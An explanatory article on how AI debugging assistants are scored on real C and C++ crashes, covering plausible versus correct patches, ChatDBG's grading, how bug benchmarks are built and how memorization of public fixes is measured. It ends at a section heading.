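# Evaluating AI debugging assistants on real-world C and C++ bugs: how success is measured and what counts as an actionable fix

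## What a debugging assistant produces and what has to be scored

An AI debugging assistant uses a large language model to examine a software failure, explain why it happened and propose a change to the code. Ordinary debugging tools display the state of a broken program and leave the diagnosis to the programmer. Researchers evaluate assistants by giving them programs with known bugs and counting the successes. Success is hard to define in C and C++, the languages of most operating systems and network libraries, because a program often crashes far from the code that needs to change.

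### Debuggers, crash stacks and sanitizers

A debugger runs another program under the programmer's control. The programmer can halt it at a chosen line (a breakpoint), move through it one line at a time and print the values of its variables. *ChatDBG* (Levin, van Kempen and colleagues, 2024), a paper on an assistant of the same name, dates the first interactive debugger to 1961. GDB and LLDB are the usual debuggers for C and C++ today.

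When a program stops, the programmer first wants to know where it stopped and how it got there. According to eCosCentric's *Debugging with GDB*, each function call creates a block of data called a stack frame, which holds the location of the call, its arguments and the function's local variables. The debugger can list these frames as a backtrace. GNU's GDB manual describes the list as starting with the running function, followed by its caller, and so on outwards. The backtrace at the moment of a crash is called the crash stack. It includes only calls still in progress, so a function that caused the crash but has already returned does not appear in it.

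This gap is common in C and C++. An ordinary build doesn't stop a program from reading or writing past the end of an array. If the stray address is in memory the program isn't allowed to access, the operating system stops the program. Otherwise the program keeps running with wrong values and may fail much later, in code unrelated to the mistake. Levin and colleagues point out that a stray write can also corrupt the stack, and with it the evidence a debugger would display.

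Sanitizers shorten the delay. AddressSanitizer, switched on when the program is compiled, adds checks around memory accesses. The program stops at the first invalid access and prints the type of error, whether the access was a read or a write, and the call stack. If the program touched memory it had already released, the report also shows where it allocated and released that memory. The checks typically double the running time, according to the *AddressSanitizer* manual from LLVM, the project behind the Clang compiler. The program stops at the first error by design, because later reports could mislead once memory is corrupted. Other sanitizers catch uses of uninitialized memory or integer overflows.

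A sanitizer can bring the stop forward to the first bad access. It cannot tell why the program made that access.

### One bug in pjsip

The C library pjsip handles internet calls and other multimedia traffic. It reads messages in a format called STUN, which helps devices behind a router learn how outside devices can reach them. A STUN message carries a series of attributes, each of which begins with a four-byte header. According to PJSIP's *pj_stun_attr_hdr* page, the header contains a 16-bit type and a 16-bit length, and the value follows it.

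*RootSink* (Sijwali, Lakshmanan et al., 2026), a collection of reproducible C and C++ crashes, uses a bug in this code as its opening example. Before pjsip's decoder processes an attribute, it compares the declared length of the value with the number of bytes left in the message, but it doesn't subtract the four bytes that the header takes up.

Suppose 12 bytes remain and the next attribute declares a value of 12 bytes. The decoder compares the two numbers and accepts the length, but the attribute's header takes up 4 of the remaining bytes, so only 8 bytes of value are there. Three calls further down, `pj_memcpy` copies 12 bytes starting just after the header, and the last 4 come from beyond the end of the buffer. The overrun cannot exceed 4 bytes, because the check rejects any declared length larger than what remains. An overrun this small may well cause no visible fault in an ordinary build,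 but a build with AddressSanitizer stops at the copy.

The crash site, which Sijwali and colleagues call the sink, is the read inside `pj_memcpy`. The proximate cause, or immediate reason for the crash, is a copy longer than its source data. The root cause is the incomplete length check in the decoder, `pj_stun_msg_decode`.

A careful reader of the crash stack would reach the decoder, because it is three frames out from the copy. For other bugs, the function that needs fixing may not be on the stack. Sijwali and colleagues found 1,162 places where one piece of the developers' fix alone was enough to stop a crash. Of these, 443 were in the crashing function, 306 were in a caller, as in pjsip, and 413 were in functions that do not appear on the crash stack.

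### Three patches that stop the crash

A programmer who looks only at the crash site might add a guard that skips or shortens any copy that would read past the end. The crashing input then does no harm, but the decoder still accepts a message with an impossible length. In the same source file, a separate routine for error-code attributes also takes its length from the header and copies a string of the corresponding size. If 12 bytes remain and the header declares 12, this routine would also read four bytes too many, and the guard on the other copy would not prevent it.

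The developers repaired the check. Korsgaard (2023), in *package/libpjsip*, reproduced their patch for Buildroot, a tool for building embedded Linux systems. The condition for rejecting a message changes as follows:

```
before:  pdu_len < attr_val_len
after:   pdu_len < attr_val_len + ATTR_HDR_LEN
```

With the numbers above, the decoder now compares 12 with 16 and rejects the message before any routine copies data. Sijwali and colleagues do not give the bug's catalogue number, but the added term and the size of the patch, eight blocks of changed lines, match CVE-2022-23537. NVD's *CVE-2022-23537 Detail* (2022), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a read past the buffer on a crafted STUN message with an unknown attribute. Besides the repaired check, the patch has seven blocks, most of which tidy up how the code defines the header size, while one adds a length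 check on the whole message. The crash stopped when Sijwali and colleagues applied only the repaired check.

A third patch might reject every message that contains an unknown attribute. That would also stop the crash, but it would reject well-formed messages too.

All three are plausible patches because they pass the available test, which in this field is usually a replay of the known crashing input. Only the repaired check is a correct patch, one that removes the root cause and keeps the program's intended behaviour. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review, treats a passed test as evidence about the behaviour the test covers, and correctness as a claim about everything the program is supposed to do.

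The gap between plausible and correct patches has been wide since the first generation of repair tools. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) describes a re-examination of three early systems on 105 benchmark defects. Each system had a correct patch for only 2 or 3 defects and a plausible but incorrect one for 8 to 24. Language models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. The tool in *PracRepair* (2026), running on GPT-4o, produced plausible patches for 413 bugs in a Java benchmark and correct ones for 333.

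The terms also vary from paper to paper. In *PatchIsland* (2026), a patch is plausible if the program compiles, no longer shows the vulnerability and still passes its functional tests. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) is stricter and counts a patch as only partial if it stops the reported crash but fails on automatically generated variants of the input. The guard in pjsip could therefore be rated plausible in one paper and partial in the other.

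Comparing a patch with the developers' own does not settle whether it is correct either. A one-line repair of the pjsip check looks quite unlike the developers' eight-block patch. In one study cited by *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed in code from the developers' versions. Human reviewers can decide such cases, but they are slow, so many patches are never judged. Authors often handle these by convention, such as counting every unreviewed plausible patch as wrong. *Decided or Open?* (2026) objects that they then report a single number as if every patch had been judged.

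### What the assistant returns

In ChatDBG, for example, the user types a question, which can be as short as "why?". The software then sends the language model the crash stack, the values of the variables in each frame, at least ten lines of source code around each call, the error message, and any commands the user has already tried. The model can issue its own debugger commands, such as moving to another frame, printing a value or looking up a definition, and the software runs each one and returns the output. At the end the model writes an explanation and either a fix or, if it has not found the cause, a few suggestions for further debugging.

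In a good session on the pjsip crash, the assistant would start at `pj_memcpy`, move up three frames to the decoder, print the two lengths, and ask how the copy could overrun when the check had passed. If it stopped at the first frame, it would probably propose the guard. Its explanation, that the copy reads past the end of the buffer, would be true but incomplete.

An assistant's explanation and its fix can also differ in quality. It might describe the missing header correctly but guard the copy anyway, or repair the check but explain the reason poorly. Both therefore need to be scored, and how that can be done depends on the form of the answer. ChatDBG shows the user its proposal, sometimes only in prose, and doesn't edit the code. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the whole source tree, the sanitizer report, the crashing input and the build commands, and the agents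 edit the files directly. A script can compile and run an edited source tree, but a person or another model has to read a paragraph of advice to score it.

### Five choices behind a success rate

A success rate depends on five choices: which bugs to test, how much the assistant may spend, how to test the explanation, how to test the patch, and how to average over repeated trials. Two studies can differ on all five and still both report "success". Levin and colleagues and Shen and colleagues differ on nearly all five.

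The two studies' bugs have little in common beyond the language. Levin and colleagues used eight real programs, most of them with memory errors. Shen and colleagues built 213 tasks and included only bugs whose fix lies outside the crash stack, to test whether agents could look beyond it. The pjsip bug would not have qualified because its fix is in the decoder, which is on the stack.

The budgets also differ widely. ChatDBG had one query per run on the C and C++ programs, at an average cost of six cents. Shen and colleagues allowed most of their agents up to five dollars per task, enough for an agent to build the program, test a patch, and try again.

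Levin and colleagues read every answer by hand and comment on the diagnosis as well as the fix. Shen and colleagues score only the code, so an agent in their study could misdescribe a bug completely without lowering its score.

How a patch is tested can by itself change the success rate substantially. Levin and colleagues judged each proposed fix against criteria they had written beforehand, with separate credit for the proximate cause and the root cause. A guard in pjsip would presumably earn credit only for the proximate cause, but it would count as a full success if the test only replayed the crashing input. Shen and colleagues also run other crashing inputs, harmless inputs and the project's own tests, so a guard that leaves the error-code routine exposed fails if any of those inputs reaches it. The same patches from their best agent, OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped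 the original crash in 97.2% of tasks and passed the full set of checks in 59.2%.

How a study averages its results is easy to overlook because the methods section usually covers it in a line or two. Levin and colleagues ran ChatDBG ten times on each program and reported the share of all runs that succeeded. *PracRepair* counts a bug as fixed if at least one of the generated patches is correct. *Characterizing Multi-Hunk Patches* (2025), which studies repairs that touch several places in the code, allows the assistant one patch per bug and reports the fraction of those patches that pass the tests.

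If an assistant repairs a given bug 30% of the time and its runs are independent, its expected score is 30% whether every run counts or only the first, although a single run per bug gives a noisier figure. If it has ten runs and one success is enough, the chance of credit is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The higher figure is useful to a programmer who can pick out the good patch among ten. With the pjsip bug, the guard and the repaired check would look the same to a programmer who had only the crashing input to test with.

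## How ChatDBG was scored on eight C and C++ programs

Levin and colleagues ran ChatDBG ten times on each of eight C and C++ programs with known bugs and read the 80 answers themselves. By their count, 36% of the answers contained a fix for the root cause, another 55% contained a fix for the proximate cause only, and about 9% contained neither. ChatDBG also explained the crash correctly in nearly every run. Which of these figures counts as the success rate depends on how they set up the runs and what they accepted as a fix.

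### What the model sees and what it can do

ChatDBG works inside an ordinary debugger, which was LLDB in this experiment. The programmer compiles the program with `-g`, which makes the compiler store a map from the machine code to source lines, variable names and types, and then runs the program in LLDB until it crashes. Debugger commands still work, and anything else the programmer types goes to the language model as a question.

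ChatDBG's first question includes the crash stack, the source code around each call, and, if the debugger can supply them, the program's command-line arguments and standard input. It also follows pointers and includes the data they point to. It hides library functions on the stack because its designers assume that the bug is more likely to be in the user's own code. If the program stopped at an assertion (a line that halts the program when a stated condition is false), the prompt instructs the model to accept the assertion as correct and look elsewhere for the mistake.

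The model then issues its own debugger commands, which ChatDBG also shows to the user. The developers added two commands to LLDB that help the model navigate unfamiliar code. `code` prints the source around a given line, and `definition` finds where the program declares a name, using clangd, a program that indexes C and C++ source code for editors. ChatDBG adds no command for editing or recompiling the program, so the model proposes its fix without testing it.

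ChatDBG starts from a program that has already stopped, so the model can inspect the final state but can't watch the execution that led to it. Levin and colleagues list a debugger that can step backwards through an execution as future work. *DebugHarness* (2026), a paper on a later agent that drives a live debugger and then writes a patch, describes a related limitation. An ordinary debugger only moves forwards, and one wrong step can change the program's state and force the agent to restart the session.

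The instructions that Levin and colleagues publish with the code include a sample answer. A small test program reads element `n * 10000` of a five-element array, and it prints seven values from outside the array before the operating system stops it at `n` = 8. When the user types `why`, the model replies that the root cause is an index outside the array. It proposes a new version of the function that checks `n` against the length of the array and then prints element `n`. This stops the crash, but it also removes the multiplication by 10,000, which the reply doesn't mention. The test program has no purpose that would show whether the multiplication was a mistake, so nobody can really say whether the fix is right. A real program has a purpose, but someone still has to write down what it requires before grading begins.

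### Eighty runs

Levin and colleagues took four bugs from BugBench and four from BugsC++, both collections of real C and C++ bugs. The programs range from 700 to 58,900 lines of code and include the compressor gzip, the parser library cpp-peglib and a YAML parser. Two of the eight bugs come from the YAML parser.

The researchers compiled the programs with Clang 17, using light optimization so that the variables and the stack would stay readable in the debugger. For bugs that do not crash an ordinary build, they used AddressSanitizer to stop the program at the first memory violation. They left the sanitizer's report out of the initial prompt because they considered such reports dense and likely to point to the symptom rather than the cause. The model therefore benefited from the early stop but had to work out the type of error from the stack and the variables.

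The language model was OpenAI's gpt-4-1106-preview, from November 2023. The query for cpp-peglib was "I am debugging cpp-peglib. Provide the root cause of this crash", followed by a request to include code. The queries for the other programs had the same form.

Levin and colleagues don't say explicitly whether the request for code was part of the same message, but the timing and wording suggest it was. A run took 27 seconds on average. In the Python part of the study, one question and answer took about 25 seconds, and a follow-up took about as long again. The phrase "queries of the form" also reads most naturally as one message with two sentences. If the request was a separate message, which the user starts in LLDB by typing `chat`, each run had two queries and the model had a second chance to analyze the bug.

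At about $0.06 a run, all 80 runs together cost roughly $4.80.

### One fix of each kind per program

Before they read the answers, Levin and colleagues wrote down two acceptable fixes for each program, one for the proximate cause and one for the root cause:

| Program | What goes wrong | Proximate-cause fix | Root-cause fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | Data from a file overflows a fixed-size buffer | Truncate the copy | Give the buffer a dynamic size |
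| GZIP | A command-line argument overflows a fixed-size buffer | Truncate the copy | Check the size, then warn or exit |
| NCOM | A command-line argument overflows a fixed-size buffer | Truncate the copy | Check the size, then warn or exit |
| POLY | A command-line argument overflows a fixed-size buffer | Truncate the copy | Check the size, then warn or exit |
| PEG | Invalid input corrupts a data structure, and the program follows a null pointer | Check that the pointer is not null | Warn or exit |
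| TIFF | A combination of command-line options leads to a division by zero | Override the option values | Warn or exit if the options are invalid |
| YAML1 | Long runs of `{` in the input cause recursion so deep that the stack overflows | Use an iterative method | Limit the depth of recursion |
| YAML2 | The parser asks to look at a next token that does not exist | Replace the assertion | Check that a token exists before looking |

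In GZIP the program copies a command-line argument into a buffer of fixed size without checking that it fits. In simplified C, the faulty line and the two fixes look like this:

```
faulty:           strcpy(buffer, name);

proximate cause:  snprintf(buffer, sizeof buffer, "%s", name);

root cause:       if (strlen(name) >= sizeof buffer) {
                      fprintf(stderr, "name too long\n");
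                      exit(1);
                  }
                  strcpy(buffer, name);
```

Suppose the buffer holds 1,024 bytes and the user passes a file path of 1,500 characters. The faulty line writes 1,501 bytes, including the zero byte that ends a C string, and overruns the buffer by 477 bytes. With the proximate-cause fix, the program keeps the first 1,023 characters and looks for a file at that shortened path. Usually no such file exists, and the user gets a confusing message about a file they never named. If one does exist, gzip compresses the wrong file. With the root-cause fix, the program rejects the path and explains why.

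In the pjsip bug, the root cause was three calls away from the crash site. In GZIP, the proximate-cause and root-cause fixes can be on neighbouring lines, and they differ in what the program does with input it cannot handle. A model can therefore locate the GZIP bug perfectly and still earn only proximate-cause credit.

YAML2 is different because the two fixes belong in different functions. A parser reads a file as a series of tokens, such as brackets, names and values, and often peeks at the next token before deciding what to do. The function that returns the next token asserts that there is one, so an input that makes the parser peek when no token remains halts the program. The proximate-cause fix replaces the assertion with an ordinary check, so that the function can return without a token, but the calling code still assumes it has one. The root-cause fix has the caller check first, so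 that the parser can treat the missing token as an error in the input.

Levin and colleagues report that ChatDBG usually recommended the check inside the function. This is odd because its prompt is supposed to tell the model to leave a failed assertion alone and look for the cause elsewhere. The model may have ignored the instruction or treated the change as a better way of enforcing the same condition, but the published results don't show which.

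The criteria make grading more predictable, but another programmer could dispute some of their judgements. For YAML1, rewriting the parser to work iteratively would stop it from exhausting the stack at any nesting depth, yet this counts as a proximate-cause fix, while a limit on depth counts as a root-cause fix. One argument for that ranking is that a long enough input could still exhaust memory in the rewritten parser, but the limit also rejects deeply nested files that may be valid. For BC, the root-cause fix is a buffer that grows with the data. An answer that made BC check the size and exit would match the accepted root-cause fix for GZIP but neither of the fixes for BC, and the table doesn't specify what credit it should get.

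In five of the eight programs, the root-cause fix is to warn or exit on bad input. An assistant that habitually advised programmers to validate input and stop would score well in this table even if it understood the bugs no better than one that habitually made the faulty operation safe, as GPT-4 seems to have done.

### 36%, 91% or nearly 100%

If every run counts equally, the percentages correspond to about 29 answers with a root-cause fix, 44 with a proximate-cause fix and 7 with neither.

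Levin and colleagues plot the rates for each program in a bar chart but don't list the percentages in the text. For BC, GZIP, NCOM and POLY, ChatDBG tended to replace the unsafe `strcpy` or `sprintf` with the length-limited `strncpy` or `snprintf`. For PEG, it found the null pointer but typically advised the programmer to skip it and continue. Root-cause fixes were relatively common for YAML1, where it often suggested limiting recursion, and for TIFF, where it often suggested validating the options.

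Even if all 20 runs on YAML1 and TIFF produced root-cause fixes, the totals imply that at least about 9 of the 60 runs (15%) on the other six programs did too. So the model sometimes found a root-cause fix for a program where it usually offered a weaker one.

One of the failures, on BC, has a cause outside the model. The faulty code comes from a grammar file, which a tool called YACC turns into C. clangd doesn't handle this case well, so ChatDBG could not properly answer the model's requests for definitions. A newer model would have the same problem unless the developers changed ChatDBG.

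ChatDBG's success rate is 36% if an answer must repair the root cause, 91% if it must give a usable fix for the crash, and close to 100% if it must explain the crash correctly. An answer on GZIP that says the argument is too long for the buffer and recommends `snprintf` fails the first rule and passes the other two. Levin and colleagues defend giving some credit to proximate-cause fixes by arguing that a programmer who has got past one crash can continue debugging. That argument is reasonable for an interactive tool, but it would be a poor reason to merge the patch.

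The highest success rate, for explanations, has the least evidence behind it. For the C and C++ programs, Levin and colleagues wrote criteria for fixes but describe none for explanations, and they give the rate only as "virtually all", without a count. An explanation of a crash may also stop well short of the root cause. In PEG, the model correctly identified the null pointer, but the pointer was null because invalid input had corrupted a data structure earlier.

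*Crash Report Enhancement with Large Language Models* (2025) graded explanations by depth and found a large gap of this kind. It compared two ways of writing crash reports with a language model, a direct prompt and an agent, and human graders examined 100 crashes. Both approaches named the method that caused the crash in all 100, but the direct prompt gave the complete root cause in only 46 and the agent in 58. The other reports stopped at the proximate cause. ChatDBG faced different crashes, so the numbers don't carry over, but they make it risky to read "explained the crash" as "found the root cause".

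The success rates people quote most often for ChatDBG come from Python programs that students wrote, not from the C and C++ programs. UMass Amherst's announcement of a prize for the tool, *Award-Winning Debugging Tool Integrates AI to Diagnose and Resolve Software Issues*, gives these rates as 67% with one query and 85% with a follow-up question. It mentions that the researchers also tested native code, but it includes no C or C++ result.

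ChatDBG's 91% on C and C++ can't be fairly compared with its 85% on Python because the standards differ too much. On Python, an answer needed both an accurate explanation and a fix that made the program meet the requirements of the student's assignment. A fix that cut off the user's input without warning would rarely meet them. If any of the C and C++ figures is comparable, it is probably the 36%.

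### Grading by reading

Levin and colleagues accepted fixes in prose as well as in code, as long as the answer spelled out every necessary change. They do not report how many people graded each answer or how often the graders agreed, and they do not mention compiling any proposed C or C++ fix or rerunning the program on the crashing input.

A fix that truncates the copy and one that exits cleanly would both pass a replay of the crashing input, but a person reading the fixes can see that truncation loses data.

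But a reader can also miss errors that a compiler or a test would catch immediately. For example, if the source string is too long, `strncpy(buffer, name, sizeof buffer)` fills the buffer completely and adds no zero byte at the end. The next function that reads the buffer as a string then reads past its end, so the fix has replaced a bad write with a bad read. The correct version copies one byte fewer and adds the zero explicitly. A grader who doesn't look for the difference could accept either version under "Truncate on copy", the criterion for four of the programs. Rerunning the program with AddressSanitizer on would probably expose the faulty version.

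Later researchers have automated this step. *Agent That Debugs* (2025) presents VulDebugger, an agent that repairs security bugs. It runs mainly on GPT-4o and, like ChatDBG, uses LLDB and clangd. After writing a patch, it tries to reproduce the vulnerability in the patched program. If the patch fails, the agent gets a description of the error and tries again, up to three times, before returning to debugging. This test catches patches that don't work, though it would accept a silent truncation in GZIP if the overflow no longer occurred. Because the test is part of the repair process, VulDebugger also gets feedback that ChatDBG never had.

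Levin and colleagues built ChatDBG and also graded its answers, so they had an interest in the result. They tried to limit this problem by fixing the criteria in advance. They also published the software, so others can rerun ChatDBG on the same programs and grade the answers themselves. The archived version won a Distinguished Artifact Award at the FSE 2025 software engineering conference, according to UMass Amherst's announcement.

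### Comparisons that are missing

Levin and colleagues compared five configurations of ChatDBG on Python, from a plain stack trace with no debugger commands to a two-question dialogue, but tested only one on C and C++. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a second question would have turned a truncated copy into a proper check. It seems plausible, since a user could ask what happens to the lost characters, but the 18-point gain from a follow-up on Python is not evidence of a similar gain on C.

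The experiment also does not show how much the debugger contributed. In GZIP, NCOM and POLY, the faulty data is a command-line argument, and ChatDBG's first prompt normally includes those arguments along with the stack. The model may therefore have had all the information it needed before it issued any commands. Runs without debugger access would have shown whether it did. For Python, such runs showed a clear benefit from letting the model issue commands.

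More recent evidence on Python is less favourable to the debugger. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) compares two agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which are real problems from Python projects. One agent could use only a debugger and the other only shell commands, and the rest of the set-up was identical. Each agent ran three times with each of two models. In any single pair of runs the two agents solved partly different tasks, but the researchers found that most of this difference came from chance rather than from the strengths of each tool, because the same agent also solves different tasks from one run to the next. Two shell runs together solved more tasks than one shell run and one debugger run.

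The study doesn't show that a debugger is useless for C. An agent with a shell can run a Python program and print any value, and Python reports an error close to where it happens, while memory corruption in C can hide the evidence. ChatDBG's model also had no shell. Still, the study shows why the 36% cannot be credited to the debugger without a run that leaves the debugger out.

The model used in the experiment is also out of date. According to release notes reproduced by Safety CLI, a service that tracks Python packages, the developers later made GPT-4o the default, so the published rates are for a model that ChatDBG now uses only if the user asks for it. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the eight-program test with a newer model, or a later paper that uses ChatDBG as a baseline on C and C++. Researchers still cite ChatDBG, for example in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger*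 (2026), a study of how accurately frontier models locate faults.

A rerun would be cheap, but it would take more than swapping in a new model. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fitted their prompts too closely to GPT-4, although they began development with the older GPT-3.5-turbo. A newer model might do better with different instructions, or might validate the input in GZIP without being prompted. The graders would then have to decide whether to keep the 2024 criteria, including the disputed ones for BC and YAML1, so that the new rate could be compared with the old.

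## Which bugs are tested, and how much a percentage from them shows

Levin and colleagues tested ChatDBG on eight C and C++ bugs from existing collections, and Shen and colleagues drew their 213 tasks from a much larger collection. These collections include only bugs that can be reproduced on demand, which excludes most real bugs. The meaning of a success rate depends on which bugs remain, and its precision depends on how many there are.

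### From a bug report to a test item

Most large collections of C and C++ crashes start with a fuzzer, a program that feeds generated inputs to another program until something goes wrong. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs fuzzers continuously on more than 1,000 open-source projects. It builds each project with sanitizers, and when an input causes a crash, it saves the input and opens a report. For most projects, it then retries the input on a new build every day and marks the bug as fixed once the input no longer causes a crash.

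Fuzzing therefore finds the bug and supplies the crashing input in one step. Rebuilding the old program years later is harder. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) attempts this for all of OSS-Fuzz's past bugs. In the paper's comparison, OSS-Fuzz's own tool for rebuilding old versions reproduced about 37% of the bugs, and in most of the other cases the program no longer compiled. For example, the tool restores the image-processing program ImageMagick to the date of the bug but uses current versions of the 15 components it relies on, which no longer work with the old code. *ARVO* also restores the components to that date and replaces dead download links (53 over eight years), which raised the rate to 81%.

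Their software then runs the crashing input on the old version, where it must crash, and on the fixed version, where it must not. If either check fails, the software excludes the bug. To find the fix, the software searches the commits, the recorded changes in a project's history. It tests the middle commit, keeps the half that must contain the fix, and repeats. This search is useful because OSS-Fuzz can point to the wrong commit. For one ImageMagick bug, 14 commits had changed 83 files between the report and the day OSS-Fuzz noticed that the crash was gone, and the commit it pointed to had only updated a change log.

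A run without a crash doesn't prove that a bug is fixed, since a program that fails to start doesn't crash either. Sijwali and colleagues, who took most of RootSink's reproduced crashes from ARVO, therefore count a run as clean only if the fuzzer's log shows that the program processed the input, and they require two such runs. Even then, the bug can remain. Shen and colleagues found an ARVO bug in the graphics library Skia whose recorded fix deletes a macro, which changes how the test program reads its input. The old crashing input no longer triggers the buffer overflow, but the overflow is still there. Mei and colleagues also found more than 300 bugs that OSS-Fuzz had marked as fixed although the saved input still crashed the latest version.

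Rebuilding ARVO bugs from source also often fails. Sijwali and colleagues tried to compile 60 of them, and both versions built for only 13. ARVO's ready-made Docker images, which package a compiled program with everything it needs to run, reproduced the crashes for all 100 bugs in a sample. In practice, anyone who uses ARVO therefore depends on images stored in one personal online account.

Written bug reports are a harder starting point because many have no usable crashing input. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started from the CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities and used language-model agents to reconstruct the bugs. One agent built the program, a second found or wrote a crashing input, and a third isolated the fix. Of the bugs that reached each stage, 81.7% passed the first, 39.4% the second and 69.2% the third, which left 200 of 898 candidates. Two of the 48 PHP bugs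 remained, compared with 21 of 34 from mruby, a small Ruby interpreter. Two of the researchers then checked the remaining bugs by hand and removed any fix that the bug report gave away. This procedure favours bugs that a language model can already rebuild and trigger, so the resulting benchmark is probably somewhat easier for later agents than the catalogue it came from.

In *Defects4C*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) found bugs by looking for fixes instead of crashes. They searched millions of GitHub commits for words such as "fix" and "bug", kept those that changed a single function, and looked for a unit test that failed before the commit and passed after it. Human reviewers accepted 248 of the 3,785 remaining candidates. Some of the rejected commits had added a feature or changed an output format, which can also make a failing test pass.

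### What each collection leaves out

Two more collections cover one project each. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) presents Live-kBench, a growing set of crashes from syzbot, Google's automated system for fuzzing the Linux kernel. *LLVM-Bench* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collects resolved issues from the LLVM compiler project.

| Collection | Where the bugs come from | Size | What it leaves out |
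|---|---|---|---|
| BugBench | C programs with known bugs | 4 bugs used for ChatDBG | In those four, everything except buffer overflows |
| BugsC++ | Bug-fix commits on GitHub | 209 bugs, 22 projects | Bugs whose fix has no recognizable commit message |
| Defects4C | Commits with a matching unit test, plus CVE entries | 350 bugs, 41 projects | Fixes that touch more than one function |
| ARVO | OSS-Fuzz crashes | 6,138 bugs, 311 projects | Crashes that don't repeat reliably or have no likely security impact |
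| SEC-bench | CVE entries, later also OSS-Fuzz | 200 bugs, later 300 | Bugs that no memory sanitizer detects |
| Live-kBench | syzbot crashes | 534 bugs, Linux kernel only | Crashes that don't recur within five attempts |
| LLVM-Bench | Issues with a merged fix and a test | 423 tasks, LLVM only | Fixes without a new test |

SEC-bench has two sizes because there are two versions. Lee and colleagues describe one with 200 bugs, and Shen and colleagues tested one with 300. Wang and colleagues criticize BugsC++ for relying on keywords in commit messages, so that some of its entries may not be bugs. They used keywords too, but a review then cut their 3,785 candidates to 248, which suggests that a keyword search alone returns many unsuitable candidates.

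Memory errors dominate the tested bugs because fuzzers and sanitizers can detect them without knowing what the program is supposed to do. Reading past the end of a buffer is a bug in any program. If gzip wrote a corrupt archive without accessing memory illegally, OSS-Fuzz would normally not report it.

In Defects4C, 72 of the 102 vulnerabilities from the CVE catalogue are memory errors, compared with only 20 of the 248 ordinary bugs (8%). Most of the other ordinary bugs are faulty conditions or mistakes with variables, inputs and function calls. The share of memory errors is probably higher than 8% in C and C++ as a whole, since a unit test catches a wrong result far more readily than an invalid memory read. Even so, a success rate on sanitizer crashes covers only some of the bugs that programmers bring to a debugging assistant.

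Concurrency bugs are scarce because they are hard to reproduce. In a race condition, two threads use the same data and the outcome depends on their timing, so a program may crash once on an input and then run cleanly on it a hundred times. OSS-Fuzz labels a crash as reproducible only if it happens every time, and ARVO includes only crashes with that label. Mei and colleagues tried their method on 100 syzbot reports and reproduced 78 of the crashes. Two of the other cases failed to build, and 20 built and ran but didn't crash, typically because of a race.

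Live-kBench makes more attempts to reproduce each crash, but its filter also favors concurrency bugs that are easy to trigger. If one crash in five attempts is enough to include a bug, a race that crashes the kernel in one run out of ten has a 41% chance of being included (1 − 0.9⁵), and one that does so in one run out of a hundred has about a 5% chance.

LLVM-Bench is the most likely to include wrong-output bugs, because its tasks require a failing test rather than a crash, and a test can catch a compiler that produces incorrect machine code. However, Tian and colleagues classify the tasks by type, component and version, which doesn't separate crashes from wrong output. Only 319 of the 423 tasks are bug fixes. The rest are optimizations or new features, so a success rate over all 423 is not strictly a debugging rate.

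Success rates can vary widely with the choice of bugs. SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Flash resolved 4.3% of the LLVM tasks, while a simpler version of the agent with the same model stopped 48.6% of the kernel crashes in Live-kBench. Part of the difference comes from scoring, because an LLVM patch has to pass the compiler's full test suite. The size of the codebase also matters. Across all the techniques Tian and colleagues tested, nearly two thirds of the incorrect patches could not be applied to the source code.

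### When the fix is already public

Most of these bugs have public fixes, and language models train on public code, so a model may reproduce the developers' patch from memory. In that case, its success would be weak evidence that it can fix a bug nobody has fixed yet. Shen and colleagues tried to measure this memorization on SEC-bench by comparing each generated patch with the developers' own.

They needed a measure that ignores differences in wording but notices differences in logic. Their score, DiffBLEU, adds four terms, each between 0 and 1:

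```
DiffBLEU = 0.3 × token match
         + 0.3 × token match, with keywords counting more
         + 0.2 × syntax match
         + 0.2 × data-flow match
```

The token terms measure how many short runs of symbols in the new patch's changed lines also occur in the developers' patch. Before counting, the software removes comments, replaces literal values such as error messages with placeholders, and keeps added lines apart from deleted ones, so that adding a check never matches removing it. The other two terms compare the code around the change. The syntax term is the share of matching grammatical structures, such as an `if` and its body. The data-flow term is the share of matching links between where a variable gets its value and where the program uses it.

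Shen and colleagues treat a patch that scores above 0.75 as memorized. With these weights, identical changed lines in completely different surroundings would score only 0.6. If the surroundings match perfectly, the token terms need to average only about 0.58 to reach the threshold. This makes it considerably easier for a patch in the same place as the developers' fix to count as memorized.

The study tested three models in two settings. In the first, a model received the faulty function and wrote a patch without seeing the rest of the project or running anything. In the second, an agent built on a model from the same family could explore the whole project, compile it and replay the crashing input.

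| Model | Model alone | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% (OpenHands) |
| Average | 11% | 25% |

Shen and colleagues suspect that agents gather more context and that this context helps the model recall more of what it memorized. But agents can also test their patches, so more of their patches presumably work, and working patches for the same bug tend to look alike. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

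When the fix is obvious, a patch that resembles the developers' is only weak evidence of memorization. In the pjsip bug, a programmer who notices the missing header will add its length to the comparison, and so write almost the same line as the developers even without having seen theirs. Shen and colleagues' own example, a bug in the image library OpenEXR, is ambiguous in the same way. Codex added the same guard as the developers, in the same place and with the same return value, but it also changed a loop bound that they had left alone, which looks more like reasoning than recall.

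Shen and colleagues checked the 0.75 threshold against human judgement. Three security researchers compared 100 generated patches with the developers' versions, and the team tuned the DiffBLEU score to their labels and then tested it on another 100. It produced no false alarms, and the researchers judged only 1.1% of the patches it classified as different to be similar. That makes DiffBLEU a good detector of similar patches, but the researchers labelled only similarity, so the check doesn't show where the similarity came from. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify memorized training data, because the companies don't publish what their models trained on.

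### Bugs from before and after the cutoff

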